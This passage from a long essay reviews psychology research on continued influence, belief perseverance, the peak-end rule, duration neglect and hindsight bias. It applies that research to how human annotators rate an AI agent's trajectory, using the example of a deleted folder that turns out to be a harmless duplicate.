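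Experiment 2 analysed 262 people. Of these, 88 had to do both tasks after every sequence, in an order they could not predict, while the others did only one task throughout. Doing both tasks now mainly affected the bids, making them less accurate. Its effect on recall was unclear. Participants with both tasks earned 39.76 credits, compared with 45.26 for the simulated memory strategy. Mason and colleagues suggest that a running average is easy to lose if you have to recall seven numbers before you can report it. An annotator who has to answer other questions before giving an overall rating might have similar trouble.

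Because this group bid on and recalled the same sequences, the researchers could also compare each person's bids with the numbers that person remembered. For most people, the average of all seven numbers predicted the bids best, either alone or together with the average of the recalled numbers. Only a few people's bids followed the recalled numbers alone. In the team's earlier experiment, *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, most participants also appeared to use a running average or a mixture of averaging and memory, and few relied purely on recall.

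The argument for a running average is that numbers people could not recall still affected their bids. But people may still have some usable memory of a number they fail to type within 15 seconds. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, made a related objection to the older evidence for online judgement, most of which came from studies that asked people to recall the original information. In two experiments, he used a measure in which participants generated the contents of memory themselves, and found a link between memory and judgement that a recall test missed.

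Experiments with number sequences test how people weight the items and what strategy they use to combine them. They can't test whether people revalue an earlier item when later news gives them a reason to, because a number's value doesn't change during the sequence. A 34 is worth 34 when it appears and is still worth 34 after the seventh number, so stepwise and final-viewpoint judgement assign it the same value.

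### Early information that survives its correction

For that, researchers need a sequence in which a later item takes back an earlier one. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) used reports of a warehouse fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes a version in which one message says that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later message says that the closet had been empty. A control group reads from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the people who had read about the materials referred to them more when they explained the fire, by about one and a half standard deviations. Johnson and Seifert called this the continued influence effect, which has since become the standard name.

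Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each question, and confirmed the original result. They also discuss an earlier attempt that found no difference between the groups. In that attempt, the control group's correction also mentioned paint and gas cylinders. Some of the effect may therefore come from merely hearing of a possible cause, whether or not the reader believed in it.

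Johnson and Seifert found that readers made as many inferences from the false information when the correction followed immediately as when it came later. This is evidence against the idea that the false item survives because readers have drawn too many conclusions from it to find and correct them all. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert also showed that discredited information influenced people's inferences if it supplied a cause for the events, but not if the account mentioned the same content only in passing. An annotator may similarly find it easier to drop an isolated misunderstanding than one that seemed to explain everything the agent did next.

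A recent experiment bears especially closely on the dispute between the two views. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a report about a waterworks that had to shut down because of dead fish in the river. One named reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said that there was no evidence for this. Each reporter was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Half of the participants learned which kind of reporter each was before reading his statement. The others learned this only after answering questions about how they understood the situation.

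About 45 minutes later, participants rated their agreement with statements that blamed the company. Among those who had known in advance how credible the reporters were, a credible accuser left more lasting suspicion, and a credible retraction removed more of it. Credibility made no difference among those who learned about it only afterwards. If people judged from their final viewpoint, those who discovered that an accusation came from an unreliable blogger would discount it as much as those who had known all along. The participants who learned late did not, which is what one would expect if they had already included the accusation in their picture of the event at its original strength.

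However, the late news was weaker than the log in the folder example, because it concerned the accuser's unreliability on another occasion, not his claim about the fish. The researchers also chose the long delay so that any immediate effect of the late information would disappear. An annotator who answers straight away might still use the information. The retraction, which addressed the accusation directly, reduced agreement on all nine questions about the situation.

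### How much usually remains

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, measure two effects separately. Suppose people rate a company at 5 if they have heard no rumour about it, at 1 after hearing a rumour, and at 4 after hearing both the rumour and its correction. The correction effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points, and the persistence effect is 5 − 4 = 1 point. A large correction effect is compatible with either view, since a correction can raise a running total simply by being good news. But if people accept the correction and judge purely from their final viewpoint, the persistence effect must be zero.

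Estimates of persistence vary widely. *Debunking*, which covered 6,878 participants, put it at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.14 to 1.33 for the correction effect. Persistence was stronger when people had thought up their own reasons to support the false claim. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, covered 32 studies with 6,527 participants and also found that correction did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. However, the average correlation was only −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well if they came after a delay or if the false claim had come from a credible source.

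Estimates of how well corrections work against scientific misinformation depend on whether researchers merge the two quantities. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) reported that attempts to debunk such claims were unsuccessful on average, with a statistically non-significant effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure pooled correction effects with persistence effects. Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but gave 0.39 for the correction effect alone. Corrections therefore do have a moderate effect in this area. They also noted that studies finding little persistence seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because researchers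 avoid publishing them. If so, the published averages exaggerate how much of the false information remains.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, distrusts all such averages, partly because meta-analyses almost always include bad studies. A more practical problem for annotators is that participants in most of these experiments judge what caused an event, whereas annotators judge how well someone or something behaved.

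Studies of impressions of people are closer to that. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some find that retracted information continues to influence impressions and others don't. One proposed explanation is that a retracted accusation continues to affect impressions only if it fits with the other things people have heard about the person. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, participants who learned that a researcher had been innocent came to view him about as favourably as participants who had never heard the accusation. This nearly complete revision matches the reversal of opinion about Francis West.

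*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19* found that corrected articles had almost no influence, on average, on people's impression of a hospital. But this average combined a score of 0.82 for negative articles with one of −0.80 for positive articles. It seems that bad news still lowered people's opinion of the hospital after it was corrected, and that people who had read false good news also ended up thinking less of the hospital. If annotators react in the same way, a false alarm will slightly lower their opinion of an agent even after they learn it was false.

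### Beliefs after a debriefing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard described a similar effect in 1975. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false reports of how well they had done. The experimenters then explained that they had decided on the reports in advance. People who had received good reports still rated their own ability more highly than those who had received bad ones. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Participants told they did well may have thought of reasons why they would be good at the task, and the debriefing does not address those reasons.

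Debriefings can succeed much better than this. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers had led 52% of participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. Immediately after the debriefing, 6.8% still believed in it, and three days later 8% did. *Debriefing works* followed people for a week after a study of fake news stories. False beliefs and false memories both declined, and most of the memories that remained were of events the person no longer believed had happened. These participants were like the viewers of *The Sixth Sense* who could still report their first reading of a scene but no longer accepted it. Remembering an earlier viewpoint therefore doesn't prove that it still affects a person's judgement.

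### Whether the remainder belongs to the final viewpoint

These results suggest that many people revise much of their first judgement, but not always all of it. We can express this with a number λ, the share of the revision that reaches the verdict, which runs from 0 for purely stepwise judgement to 1 for pure final-viewpoint judgement. In the folder example, the deletion then counts as −4 + 6λ, and the equal-weight total for the trajectory is 6λ. With λ = 0.75, the total is 4.5, which is still higher than the rival trajectory B's score of 3. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the annotator would choose the first trajectory over B with a probability of about 0.82, compared with 0.95 for complete revision. If λ falls below one half, the preference switches to B.

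Any λ below 1 is a problem for the pure final-viewpoint account. If the watcher accepts that the deletion was harmless but their earlier fright still affects the verdict, part of the verdict comes from an earlier viewpoint.

A defender of the final-viewpoint account can reply that the watcher's viewpoint at the end includes any remaining fright, since θ covers moods as well as beliefs. Someone who has read the log and still feels uneasy about the deletion sees it, at the end, as slightly uncomfortable. Its final value is perhaps −1, and a watcher who uses that value is still judging from their final viewpoint.

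This reply is clearly right in some cases. If a reader of the waterworks story suspects that the company has covered its tracks, the remaining blame is their considered opinion. *To be continued* describes newer theories on which misinformation keeps its influence through motivation and reasoning, even in people who have stored the retraction and can retrieve it. However, some of the remaining influence may not be considered opinion. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that misinformation can affect people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember that it has been corrected. Some of them may reject the false claim when asked about it directly, but still rely on it when they answer a different question.

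The reply also goes too far if it counts everything that lingers as part of the final viewpoint. A purely stepwise judge has a running total in their head at the end, and this total affects their answer. If the total counts as part of their final viewpoint, then every verdict is a final-viewpoint judgement, and the two views no longer disagree. To keep them apart, the final viewpoint has to mean the value the person would now give to the step itself. Suppose the watcher says at the end that the deletion was worth +2, but gives the whole trajectory the score it would deserve if the deletion were worth −1. The 3-point difference then can't come from how they now see the deletion.

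## The view that a few moments stand for the whole

Every step can count in both final-viewpoint and stepwise judgement. A third possibility is that people looking back on a sequence recall a few moments and judge the whole by those. The person watching the shared drive would then judge the agent by the deletion and the log, and how well it had sorted the loose files would hardly matter. Most of the evidence comes from studies of pain, films and everyday moods, so it concerns how people felt more than how they judged someone's conduct.

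### Snapshots instead of a film

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, introduce the idea with a line from the novelist Milan Kundera: "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". Someone who replayed a film in memory could add up its good and bad seconds, but a few photographs have no length, so someone who looks through them can only average the impressions they give.

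Fredrickson and Kahneman turn the two images into two rules of judgement. Under the first, temporal integration, people add up what they felt over time, so every extra painful minute makes the whole worse. The argument for this rule is that if nine painful injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, the total is a sum. Under the second rule, people take a weighted average, with weights that add up to one however long the episode lasts. Adding a minute that hurts less than the others can then make people judge the whole episode less bad.

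The peak-end rule is a weighted average in which nearly every moment has a weight of zero:

retrospective rating ≈ (most intense momentary rating + last momentary rating) / 2

The formula doesn't include duration, so it implies duration neglect, which Fredrickson and Kahneman define as little or no *independent* effect of duration. People may still rate a longer ordeal as worse if the pain keeps growing, but only because its peak or end is worse.

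The first evidence came from people judging someone else's discomfort. Varey and Kahneman (1992) gave participants lists of ratings, from 0 to 10, that a stranger had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. Participants judged 2-5-8-4 less bad than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. Summing the ratings would make the longer list worse, at 19 against 15. The peak-end rule, which averages the worst and last ratings, gives 6 for the longer list and 8 for the shorter one, matching the participants' order. Across all the lists, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration for only another 3%.

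### The founding experiments

Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied people's own feelings. In their first experiment, 32 students watched short film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each of the twelve test clips had a short version of about half a minute and a long version roughly three times as long. Each student saw six clips in the short version and the other six in the long version. While watching, they moved a slider to show how they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

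The long unpleasant clips scored 65 out of 100 for discomfort and the short ones 55. The long and short pleasant clips scored 53 and 50, which was not a significant difference. Length mattered for the unpleasant clips because people's discomfort grew as they watched, as their slider ratings showed. For each student, the researchers correlated the overall ratings with the sum of the most extreme slider rating and the average over the last ten seconds. The mean correlation was 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation with the peak alone was slightly higher (0.76). With peak and end held constant, length had almost no relation to the overall rating (0.06 and −0.02). The long clip of a puppy playing with a flower scored lower than the short one, although viewers had enjoyed nearly all of the extra time.

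In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips after seeing them all and gave no slider ratings. Length again had little influence, so the slider had not caused the neglect of duration. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among students who knew about the ranking in advance and 0.12 among those who did not, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

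Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested the rule in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most still found this unpleasant, but less so. Half of the students began with the long trial. All of them expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 (69%) chose the longer one, although the shorter one would have caused them less pain overall.

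People's choices depended on how the longer trial had ended for them. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose to repeat the longer trial, as did five of the other eleven, who felt little or no relief. When the team repeated the experiment without live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. On average, the original participants correctly judged which trial had lasted longer, but they gave this little weight when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, but whether a better ending can be worth extra pain is a separate question from how people judge the experience.

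In a study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients rate their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Fredrickson and Kahneman, in an early account of the study, report 101 patients and procedures lasting between 4 and 69 minutes. Discomfort at the worst moment and in the last few minutes together predicted the patients' overall judgements well, both immediately afterwards and a month later, but the length of the procedure did not. The doctor and nurse also rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the minute-by-minute ratings, and their judgements followed the same pattern. Their position was a little like an annotator's, because they had watched the pain rather than felt it.

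These are correlations, and patients with a painful ending may have had a harder procedure in other ways. A randomised trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) addressed this by adding a period of milder pain to the end of some patients' colonoscopies. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) reports that the addition improved patients' later evaluations and made them more likely to have another colonoscopy. It also mentions the objection that the colonoscopy studies may not generalise because most of the patients were under the influence of anaesthesia.

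Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate the whole life of a fictional person. People rated a very happy life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some extra years that were pleasant but less happy. They rated a miserable life as better if some less miserable years followed. This is the same pattern as 2-5-8-4, but over decades. But a life has a plot, and readers may have felt that the later years changed the meaning of the earlier ones, so the result is harder to explain by weights alone than a preference between two tubs of cold water.

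### What a high correlation can hide

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from this research. Peak and end correlated with retrospective ratings at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability were smaller, and duration had almost no effect. Alaybek had found nearly the same correlation, 0.57, in a dissertation, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (2020), which covered 85 studies of peaks and 95 of endings.

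However, the plain average of all the moments predicted retrospective ratings about as well. An experience that is good on average usually has a good best moment and a good ending, so peak and end will correlate with the verdict even if the person has averaged everything. Suppose the verdict depends only on the average, plus some unrelated noise. Then:

r(verdict, peak) = r(verdict, average) × r(average, peak)

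The same holds for the end. We can apply this formula to data from *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), which studied happiness in everyday life. Several times a day for four weeks, 1,889 people in four samples reported how happy they felt, giving 131,575 reports in all. Afterwards they answered one or two of three questions about their happiness. The peak is the happiest report, and the end is the last one.

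| Question at the end | Peak: observed correlation | Peak: expected from the average alone | End: observed correlation | End: expected from the average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy "in general" | 0.48 | 0.68 × 0.57 = 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.68 × 0.63 = 0.43 |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.34 | 0.58 × 0.57 = 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.37 |
| Estimated average of one's own reports | 0.42 | 0.74 × 0.57 = 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.47 |

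The expected values are approximate because only some participants answered the second and third questions, while the correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 come from everyone. Still, when people estimated their average report, the correlation of 0.42 with their happiest moment was what we would expect if that moment had no special influence. Scharbert and colleagues reached the same conclusion with regressions that included the average. The peak and the end both improved predictions of answers to the first question, only the end did for the second, and neither did for the third. Even for the first question, adding both raised the share of explained variation only from 45.7% to 48.1%. The researchers also defined peaks and ends as whole days and whole weeks, and in total 10 of the 18 effects they tested were significant.

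The early studies do not clearly separate the two explanations either. The average of 2-5-8-4 is 4.75 and the average of 2-5-8 is 5, so people who averaged all the numbers would also judge the longer list less bad. In the film study, Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each viewer's average feeling, but left it out because it added no information beyond the peak and end.

Liersch and McKenzie repeated the experiment with the lists and analysed each person's verdicts separately. Among the 37 students who saw lists like the original ones, a plain average best explained the verdicts of 59%, and peak and end best explained the verdicts of only 19%. Yet the group's average verdicts correlated almost equally with both rules, at 0.87 for the plain average and 0.84 for peak and end. When the researchers removed the 19%, the correlation with the plain average rose to 0.95 and the correlation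 with peak and end fell to 0.63. The minority who used peak and end had made it look as though the whole group might be using it.

Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two conditions under which both rules rank experiences similarly. The first is that people perceive the same thing differently, and the second is that impressions persist, so each moment feels much like the one before. Both seem likely when annotators watch an agent, because some are more easily alarmed than others, and anyone the deletion alarms will probably stay uneasy for several steps.

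### An experiment that changes single moments

Researchers can tell the rules apart by changing one moment in a long sequence, which barely affects the average but may greatly affect the peak or the end. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, did this with an app for learning English words.

In the first study, 32 Chinese students learned either four or eight words and finished on a check-in page. The eight-word task took 115 seconds and the four-word task 61, but the two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly. Overall ratings correlated at 0.761 with the average of peak and end, and at only 0.314 with the average over all pages. However, the longer task also involved more work, and with 16 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect of length.

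In the second study, 56 students learned eight words. Xie and Li gave some of them a more colourful completion page with cartoon figures, some a similarly improved check-in page, some both, and some neither. They chose the completion page because it had most often been the peak in the first study. Students rated the pages and the whole task from −4 to 4. The improved completion page scored 3.35 and the plain one 2.06, while the improved check-in page scored 2.82 and the plain one 1.68.

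We can use these scores to calculate the peak-end rule's prediction for a typical student, treating the better of the two pages as the peak.

| Pages improved | Predicted by peak and end | Actual overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2.06 + 1.68) / 2 = 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Completion page only | (3.35 + 1.68) / 2 = 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Check-in page only | (2.82 + 2.82) / 2 = 2.82 | 2.69 |
| Both | (3.35 + 2.82) / 2 = 3.09 | 2.87 |

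The predictions are close to the actual ratings. They could also explain why improving a second page helped much less than improving the first, a result that Xie and Li describe as non-additive. If only the check-in page is improved, it becomes both the peak and the end and counts twice. If the completion page is then improved too, it replaces the check-in page only as the peak. The plain average predicts the ratings much less accurately. The percentages in the first study imply that the eight-word task had about 19 pages, so making one of them 1.1 points more pleasant should raise the average by about 0.06, but improving the check-in page alone raised the overall rating by 1.09.

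This calculation uses group averages and doesn't account for students who liked some other page best. The ceiling of 4 may also have limited how much a second improvement could add. Xie and Li collected the page ratings after the task, while students watched a replay, so these are not strictly momentary ratings.

### Where the rule weakens

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews when the peak and end of an experience predict how people later rate it. In their account, this peak-end rule predicts ratings best for strong feelings and for experiences that divide into clear parts. For calmer or more varied experiences, the average often predicts ratings as well or better. One study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days found that the average over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being.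 A study of meals found clear duration neglect but hardly any effect of peaks or ends, so people can neglect duration without following the peak-end rule.

Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, studied how people rated whole days, with samples from the United States (810 people), France (820) and Denmark (805). She used the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. According to Li and colleagues, the average feeling, with each episode weighted by its length, best predicted how people rated the day, and they largely ignored its end. Peaks mattered mainly when people compared the day with others. The last episode of a day is often an uneventful evening, which may explain why it had so little effect. But people reconstructed the episodes after the day was over, so their view of the whole day may have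 influenced those reports.

Peaks and ends also lose their influence with time. Li and colleagues cite a study in which peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations better after short intervals than after long ones. The change came somewhere between three and seven weeks, after which people relied more on general knowledge about the kind of event. Annotators usually answer within minutes, so this limit hardly affects them.

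The way a sequence appears on the page could matter more. Liersch and McKenzie showed another 38 students the same discomfort ratings in bar charts, each with room for 50 minutes. These students rated longer episodes as worse, so they did not neglect duration. Adding up the ratings best explained the judgements of the largest group (37%), compared with 5% of those who saw plain lists. Peak and end best explained the judgements of 34%.

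In a second experiment with 120 students, the researchers cut off some of the charts where the episode ended. Duration had less effect with these charts, and the share of people whose judgments were consistent with adding up the bars fell from 33% to 13% or 18%, depending on the chart. People had apparently judged how much of the chart the bars filled, which is equivalent to adding them up only if every chart covers the same span of time. Likewise, an annotator who scrolls through a complete list of an agent's actions might weight them differently from one who watches them in a video.

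What counts as the end also depends on what the person expects to happen next. In a study by Fredrickson (1991), which Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, pairs of new acquaintances talked for several hours. Some thought they would not meet again, and others expected to continue on another day. Feelings during the last conversation closely matched the verdict on the whole relationship only among those who thought the contact was over, although the last conversation was just as recent for the others. An annotator who thinks an agent has paused may therefore give the last visible step less weight than one who thinks the job is done.

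In *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2002), Fredrickson later called the evidence for peaks and ends robust but qualified. She suggested that people give the most weight to the most meaningful moments, those from which they learn most about themselves. If people judge others in a similar way, the most revealing moment in the shared drive might be when the agent compared the two folders file by file, even though this neither frightened nor delighted the watcher.

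### Heavy endings and unrevised beginnings

The peak-end rule gives the last moment heavy weight, but it is not a form of final-viewpoint judgement, because it takes its values from the momentary ratings. In the film study, the peak was the furthest the viewer moved the slider, and the viewer chose that position before knowing how the clip would end. In the shared drive example, the good ending partly offsets the fright, but the deletion is still rated −4.

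Once the watcher revises the deletion's rating to +2, it is no longer the most intense moment, because the log is rated higher. Reinterpretation can therefore change which moments stand for the whole, as well as their ratings. The original rule does not allow for this, because it identifies the peak from the live ratings.

The founding experiments provide little evidence about whether people revise the values they remember, because participants had almost no reason to revise them. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose clips without a plot that showed the same kind of image throughout. The end of a film of breaking waves does not change the meaning of the first wave, and warmer water does not reveal that the earlier cold water was harmless. Unrevised ratings predicted the verdicts well in these experiments, but they might be much less accurate after a surprise like the log.

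### Whether the ending colours earlier moments

One experiment did include a reversal. Carmon and Kahneman recorded how people felt while they waited in simulated queues. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman, people who joined an unusually short queue were pleased, apparently because they hoped to finish soon, and they stayed pleased for quite a while even if the queue moved slowly. When they gave up hope of a short wait, their mood turned sharply negative. Their overall ratings reflected only this disappointment.

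The peak-end rule can explain this if the disappointment was both the most intense moment and the last. But the people in the queue had also learned that their earlier pleasure rested on a false hope. They may have remembered the pleasure and given it no weight, or may have come to see that part of the wait as wasted time. Either would produce the same overall rating. To tell them apart, Carmon and Kahneman would have had to ask people afterwards how good the first few minutes had been.

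The cold-water study comes closer to such a question. After choosing, participants compared the two trials on several scales from −5 to +5. On average, they rated the longer trial 0.91 points less cold *at its most extreme moment*, although the lowest water temperature was the same in both. The difference fell slightly short of the usual threshold for significance (t = 1.90). Those who thought one trial had been colder at its worst also tended to say that it had caused more discomfort overall (correlation 0.69). The milder ending may therefore have made the worst moment seem milder, but participants had already made their choice and may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

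People can remember an experience as better or worse than they rated it at the time, even without a special ending. In the second film experiment, students who did not know in advance that they would rank the clips put the puppy and the penguins higher than informed students did, and the waves and the flight over Africa lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculate that the uninformed students judged the pleasant clips partly by the idea of them. The idea of a puppy with a flower is delightful, even if watching one for a minute and a half is tedious. The gap between the remembered value and the momentary rating seems to come from a general notion of puppies, not from anything at the end of the clip.

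The problem is worse when people rate the parts only after the end. Li and colleagues surveyed 324 patients shortly after a doctor's visit about the process of the visit, its high points and its final stage. Ratings of all three correlated almost equally with trust in the doctor (0.84, 0.83 and 0.86). They warn that answers collected in one sitting are open to halo effects, in which a general impression influences every answer. A patient who leaves content may rate all three parts generously, which makes them look equally important.

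A direct test requires ratings of the same early moment made both before and after the ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman collected slider ratings during each clip, but at the end of the session they asked viewers to repeat only their overall ratings. Xie and Li collected page ratings only after the task. Their second study could provide an indirect test, because some students saw the same completion page but different endings. If students who saw the improved check-in page also rated the unchanged completion page more highly, the ending probably affected how they judged the earlier page. But the reported comparison of completion page ratings combines students who saw different endings, so it cannot show whether this happened.

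Kahneman and colleagues asked participants to rate their discomfort with a slider during each cold-water trial and, after making their choice, to draw a curve of the discomfort they had felt from moment to moment. They report the slider ratings, the choices and the comparisons between trials, but do not compare the curves with the slider ratings. If the curves for the first minute of the longer trial were lower than the slider ratings, and those for the shorter trial were not, the milder ending would have changed how people remembered the earlier pain. That would be a distortion of memory rather than a reinterpretation, since the first minute had hurt equally in both trials.

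## Whether knowing the outcome changes the judgement of earlier steps

Stepwise judgement requires people to give early steps the values they had before the ending was known. If people can't set the ending aside when they look back, their final viewpoint will partly affect the verdict even when they try to keep it out. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by telling people how a story ended and then asking for a judgement that should not depend on the ending.

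The log in the folder example doesn't test this well, because reading it corrects a mistake about what the agent did. Suppose instead that the agent checks only whether another folder has the same name and size, and that in 90% of such cases the two folders are identical. The agent then deletes one of them, acting on the same information in two versions of the story, but in one version nothing is lost and in the other the project is gone.

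A watcher who learns of the loss may believe that the risk was about 30% all along. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely or foreseeable once it is known. Another watcher may accept that the risk was 10% and still judge the deletion a worse decision than they would have if the files had survived. This is outcome bias, which affects how people judge the quality of a decision rather than the probability of its outcome, so a person can show either bias without the other.

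### A war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events. These were the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two people in psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome was, given the account, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

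These are the averages for the war, from 100 English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests, using two of the events twice with different students. Reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

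Giving an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened is not necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of drawing blue next is 50%. If the next ball is blue, it is reasonable to think the chance had been a little higher, because the ball is evidence about the mix. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the estimate rises from 50% to about 57% (4/7). Similarly, a student who reads that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare.

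Fischhoff's second experiment ruled out this justification. Another 80 students read the accounts with an ending but had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, so the ending should not have affected their answers. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students without an ending had in 13 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points. The difference in the first experiment was 10.8 points, so the instruction removed only about 15% of the effect, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

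However, we calculate from the reported averages that the mean rise was only about 1 point for the war, compared with about 12 points for the other three events. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result for the war other than sampling error.

In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. On average, students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than students who had not. So people also have trouble working out what somebody else could have expected at the time. An annotator would need to work this out to judge an agent by the information it had.

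Fischhoff also asked how relevant each detail of an account had been to the outcome. One detail of the war was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students without an ending rated its relevance at 4.28. Those who read of a British victory rated it at 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory at 4.11. On 128 of 184 details, the ratings of students who had to ignore the ending shifted in the same direction as those of students who were free to use it. This looks more like a change in weight than in value, because the reverses came to seem more important without seeming better or worse.

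### Three ways of having known it all along

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three components of the bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew beforehand that it would. They argue that the components have partly different causes, although they call the evidence for this sparse.

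Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Ross Perot's former supporters misremembered their feelings in a similar way. An annotator who tries to recall how risky a step first looked may make the same error.

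The ending can also change what people remember of earlier events. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli in which some participants read about a romantic encounter that ended in rape, while others read no such ending. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it.

The feeling that an outcome was inevitable depends more on whether people can explain it. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias grows when an ending makes the story coherent. A surprising ending increases it only if people find an explanation for the surprise. An agent's log could provide such an explanation, and an annotator who has read it may feel that the reassuring ending was inevitable.

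How foreseeable people think an outcome was depends partly on whose reputation is at stake. People tend to say they could not have foreseen a failure that they could have prevented, while bystanders are more inclined to say they knew it would happen. Annotators are bystanders, so they might blame an agent for missing a danger that they also missed while watching.

Hindsight bias may also be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication, describes the original study, in which Groß, Kreis and colleagues found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only the true values of other objects in the same domain. The bias went along with better estimates of new objects. If the finding extends to annotators, experience with many trajectories could make them better at judging new ones but worse at remembering how they first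 judged earlier ones.

### Replications that disagree

Two recent teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, and reached different conclusions. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people made judgements about the future rather than the past. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested Brazilian participants following a plan they had preregistered.

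| Replication | Participants | Original experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Study 1 | 890 | Fischhoff, Experiment 2 | Effect found, mean d = 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues, Study 2 | 608 | Slovic and Fischhoff, Experiment 1 | Effect found, mean d = 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 | Fischhoff, Experiment 2 | No significant difference; d = 0.12 when pooled |

Here d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. The pooled estimate of 0.12 comes from an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons. Seda and colleagues report its 95% confidence interval as 0.07 to 0.37, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate, because the interval should be almost symmetrical around it and the midpoint is 0.22. The estimate may be a misprint for 0.22. If a minus sign is missing before 0.07, the midpoint is 0.15, which is closer to 0.12, and the interval includes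 zero. So the abstract leaves it unclear whether this sample showed a small effect or no detectable effect. On any of these readings, the effect is much smaller than the 0.60 in Chen and colleagues' study.

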